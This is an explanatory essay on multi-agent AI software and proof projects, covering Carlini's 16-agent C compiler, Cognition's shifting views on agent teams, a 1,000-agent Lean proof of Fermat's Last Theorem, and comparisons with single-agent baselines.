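Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests. An agent in an endless loop works to pass its tests, so a faulty test leads it to solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that build open-source programs with the new compiler, and added tests when he saw the agents repeat a mistake. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features as they added new ones, so he set up continuous integration, which runs the tests automatically on each change, with stricter rules against changes that break working code.

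He also adapted the tests to the model's weaknesses. They print a few lines at most and write the details to a file, which saves space in the context window. An agent tracks time poorly and may spend hours on tests, so a fast option runs a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stays the same from run to run, so the agent can tell whether its change broke something, but the samples differ between agents. Sixteen independent samples of 10% would cover about 81% of the tests (1 − 0.9¹⁶), so the rest need full runs or new samples.

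The agents wrote the code without supervision, but a person spent much of the project improving the checks on their work. By contrast, a ChatDev user supplies only a sentence describing the software they want.

### What the compiler can build

The compiler can build a working version of Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg, as well as the game Doom, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

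The agents' compiler has several gaps. An x86 computer starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so on x86 it uses GCC, an established open-source C compiler, to compile the code for this stage. The agents' assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a file that runs, were unfinished, and the demonstration used GCC's. The compiler fails on some projects, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits but only partly succeeded, because fixes kept breaking features that already worked.

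Chris Lattner, the compiler engineer known for LLVM and Swift, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison. Willison took from the review that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates the implementation.

The backbone model made a large difference. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not build any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could build Linux.

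### Sixteen agents and one bug

Splitting the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the suite, each agent took a different small open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

Working in parallel stopped helping when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The test was whether the whole kernel started, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, wrote their own fixes and overwrote each other's, making no more progress than one agent would have.

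The solution was a new test that used GCC as a reference, compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, an agent could narrow down the fault by repeatedly giving half of the suspect files back to GCC and testing again. Because agents tested different random files, they found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

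The team became useful again because a better test broke one large problem into many small ones, not because any agent changed its behaviour or role. The test needed a finished compiler to compare with, and most people who commission new software have no such reference.

### Where specialised roles returned

At first all the agents had the same job, but Carlini later gave some of them specialised ones. One merged duplicate code, one made the compiler itself faster, and one worked on making the compiled programs more efficient. A fourth criticised the design of the compiler, which was written in Rust, from a Rust developer's viewpoint and restructured the code. A fifth wrote documentation.

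Most of these jobs cover qualities that the main tests cannot detect, such as whether code repeats an existing function. The roles' effect is hard to judge because there was no run without them. The Rust code ended up reasonable but well below an expert's standard, and the compiled programs stayed slow despite an agent dedicated to their speed.

ChatDev has a reviewer and writes documentation too, but it assigns every role in advance and ties it to a phase. The two kinds of project differ in most other ways as well:

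| | ChatDev project | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | Fixed phases | Each agent chooses its next task |
| How agents share information | Conversation in pairs | Code, claims and notes in one repository |
| What later agents receive | Request, decisions, latest program | Everything in the repository |
| Who judges the work | A reviewer agent, then a check for crashes | Test suites and real programs |
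| Work in parallel | None, one dialogue at a time | 16 sessions |
| Typical size | 144 lines | 100,000 lines |
| Tokens per line | About 160 | About 21,400 |

The last row uses Qian and colleagues' GPT-3.5 figures for ChatDev. Building the compiler took over a hundred times as many tokens per line as ChatDev used, so the experiment is no evidence that sharing a repository takes fewer tokens than conversation. Much of the difference is probably due to the difficulty of the program, since every change to a compiler has to leave thousands of earlier results intact.

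### Cognition's argument against splitting the work

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had published a well-known case against such teams eight months earlier in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). In its example, a main agent is asked to clone Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The main agent assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misreads its task and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario, and the second builds a bird that moves wrongly. The main agent then has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

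Yan thinks sending both subagents the original request is not enough, because in a real task, earlier conversation and the results of earlier commands may also affect what the request means. The first principle is therefore to share full records of the work, not just messages.

Even then the bird and the background may have clashing styles. Each subagent makes many small decisions that nobody specified, and neither can see the other's decisions while they work at the same time. The second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results. This adds to Tran and Kiela's point about information lost in messages, because even a perfect record of the past would not prevent conflicts between decisions that the subagents have not yet made when they start.

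Yan's default is one agent working sequentially, with a second model to condense the history when a task no longer fits in the context window. He allowed that agents might one day resolve conflicts by talking, as engineers do, but judged that in 2025 collaborating agents produced only fragile systems. He made the same case in a session that September, and the host summarised it in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025).

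The argument rests on examples and Cognition's experience, not measurements. Khatua and colleagues' later experiment supports it, since pairs of agents succeeded about half as often as one agent. The compiler project's merge conflicts and overwritten fixes were also conflicts of this kind. The duplicated code may be another example, although Carlini attributes it to a general habit of language models, and a single agent might have duplicated code too.

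Conflicts between agents did not stop the compiler project, partly because many of the decisions had already been made. The C language defines what a program should do, and GCC shows how a working compiler handles a given program. If two agents made incompatible choices, a test was likely to fail, whereas tests for a video game would not detect that its bird and background belong to different games.

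### What Cognition has built since

Ten months after the first essay, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition was using several agents in its own products. He still rejects swarms in which many agents write code in parallel. He now says that only one agent should write while others give advice.

The clearest case is code review. Devin Review, a separate agent, finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, and about 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors or security holes. It works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code, which qualifies the first principle of 2025. Yan says that a reviewer without the user's instructions can question a bad one, and that a short context helps it notice details. The second reason agrees with Zeng's and Lyu's results, where starting with an empty context seemed to help. Devin then uses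 what it knows of the user's wishes to decide which of the reviewer's comments to act on.

These figures come from the company that sells both agents. They do not show how many of the bugs Devin would have found by rereading its own changes in a new session.

In a second pattern, a cheap, fast model can query a stronger one. The results were disappointing with Cognition's SWE-1.5 as the cheap model, because it was bad at choosing when to query the stronger model and what to put in the query. Pairing Claude with GPT worked better, with each model handling the subtasks it was good at.

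Cognition's own product, Devin, now also offers a design closer to the one the company once warned against. A manager agent can split a large task, start child Devins on the parts, coordinate them and combine the results. Yan says that managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, that agents acted as if their children could see the same information they could, and that children did not pass on discoveries that mattered to the others. Cognition has worked on all three problems and is still making improvements.

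This fits awkwardly with the rule of one writer, since the children do the work and may well write code at the same time. The rule could still hold within each part, for example if a migration touches a dozen services and each child has its own. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one treats another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle as long-lived equals without a hierarchy.

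Yan also comments that the C compiler, like other large demonstrations, has a simple success criterion that a computer can check, which most real software lacks.

Better models may weaken one reason for splitting work among agents, which is that a single agent loses track on long tasks. In *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic customer story, Cognition's Alberti says that agents before Claude Fable 5 could stay on task for perhaps an hour at most, and that the newer model is a clear improvement.

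### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's next large experiment used a task whose output was checked even more strictly. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

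Anthropic had already produced such a proof in September 2026, using dozens of agents directed by a researcher and a specialised platform called Prove2Me. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. Prove2Me fixed this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so agents could look up which statements were ready to work on.

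The November team had neither the platform nor the researcher. Its organisation resembles the compiler project's, with three changes:

- A shared SQL database replaced the folder of claims. The agents used it to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, and it can handle a thousand agents writing at once.
- One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, who could ask it about unclear tasks. The compiler team had no lead.
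- Each agent had its own virtual machine. When agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

Git still merged the results, and a grader checked each proof submitted to the main branch. The software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining. For safety, the agents had no internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed their actions.

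| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The second team was nine times as fast and used a third as many output tokens, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of its size or its simpler tools, because the team also had a newer model. It started with 60 statements to prove, which outlined the steps to follow, and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved.

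Proofs suit parallel work unusually well because, once a statement is fixed, other agents can use it without needing to know how it was proved. The small decisions that Yan worries about then affect only that proof. But a program's parts depend on each other in ways that their descriptions often omit, as in the Lua interpreter that Lyu's subagents wrote.

### The missing run with one agent

Carlini's account includes no single-agent control. One agent in the same loop, with the same tests and the same $20,000, might have produced a better or worse compiler. It would have taken much longer, since two weeks of 16 agents is about 32 weeks of one, so the experiment best supports the benefit of speed. Martin compares two teams, which also does not show what one agent would have done. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) likewise compares an old swarm with a new one, at the coding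 company Cursor. Both built the database SQLite from scratch, and the better coordinated swarm reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

Two other experiments from autumn 2026 did include the missing single-agent baseline, on smaller tasks. For *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), Vals AI ran GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on Vibe Code Bench, alone and as teams, at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant, for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Raising a single agent's reasoning effort was an alternative to adding agents.

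Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested a design much closer to the compiler team's, in which agents without roles share a directory of files. They compared it with the best result from the same number of agents working separately. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents with a shared directory compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four separate agents reached 3,160. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, a communicating team solved as much as a group of independent agents four times its size. Park and colleagues found that the advantage depends on plenty of computing power and a clear measure of progress, and that independent agents may do better when either is missing.
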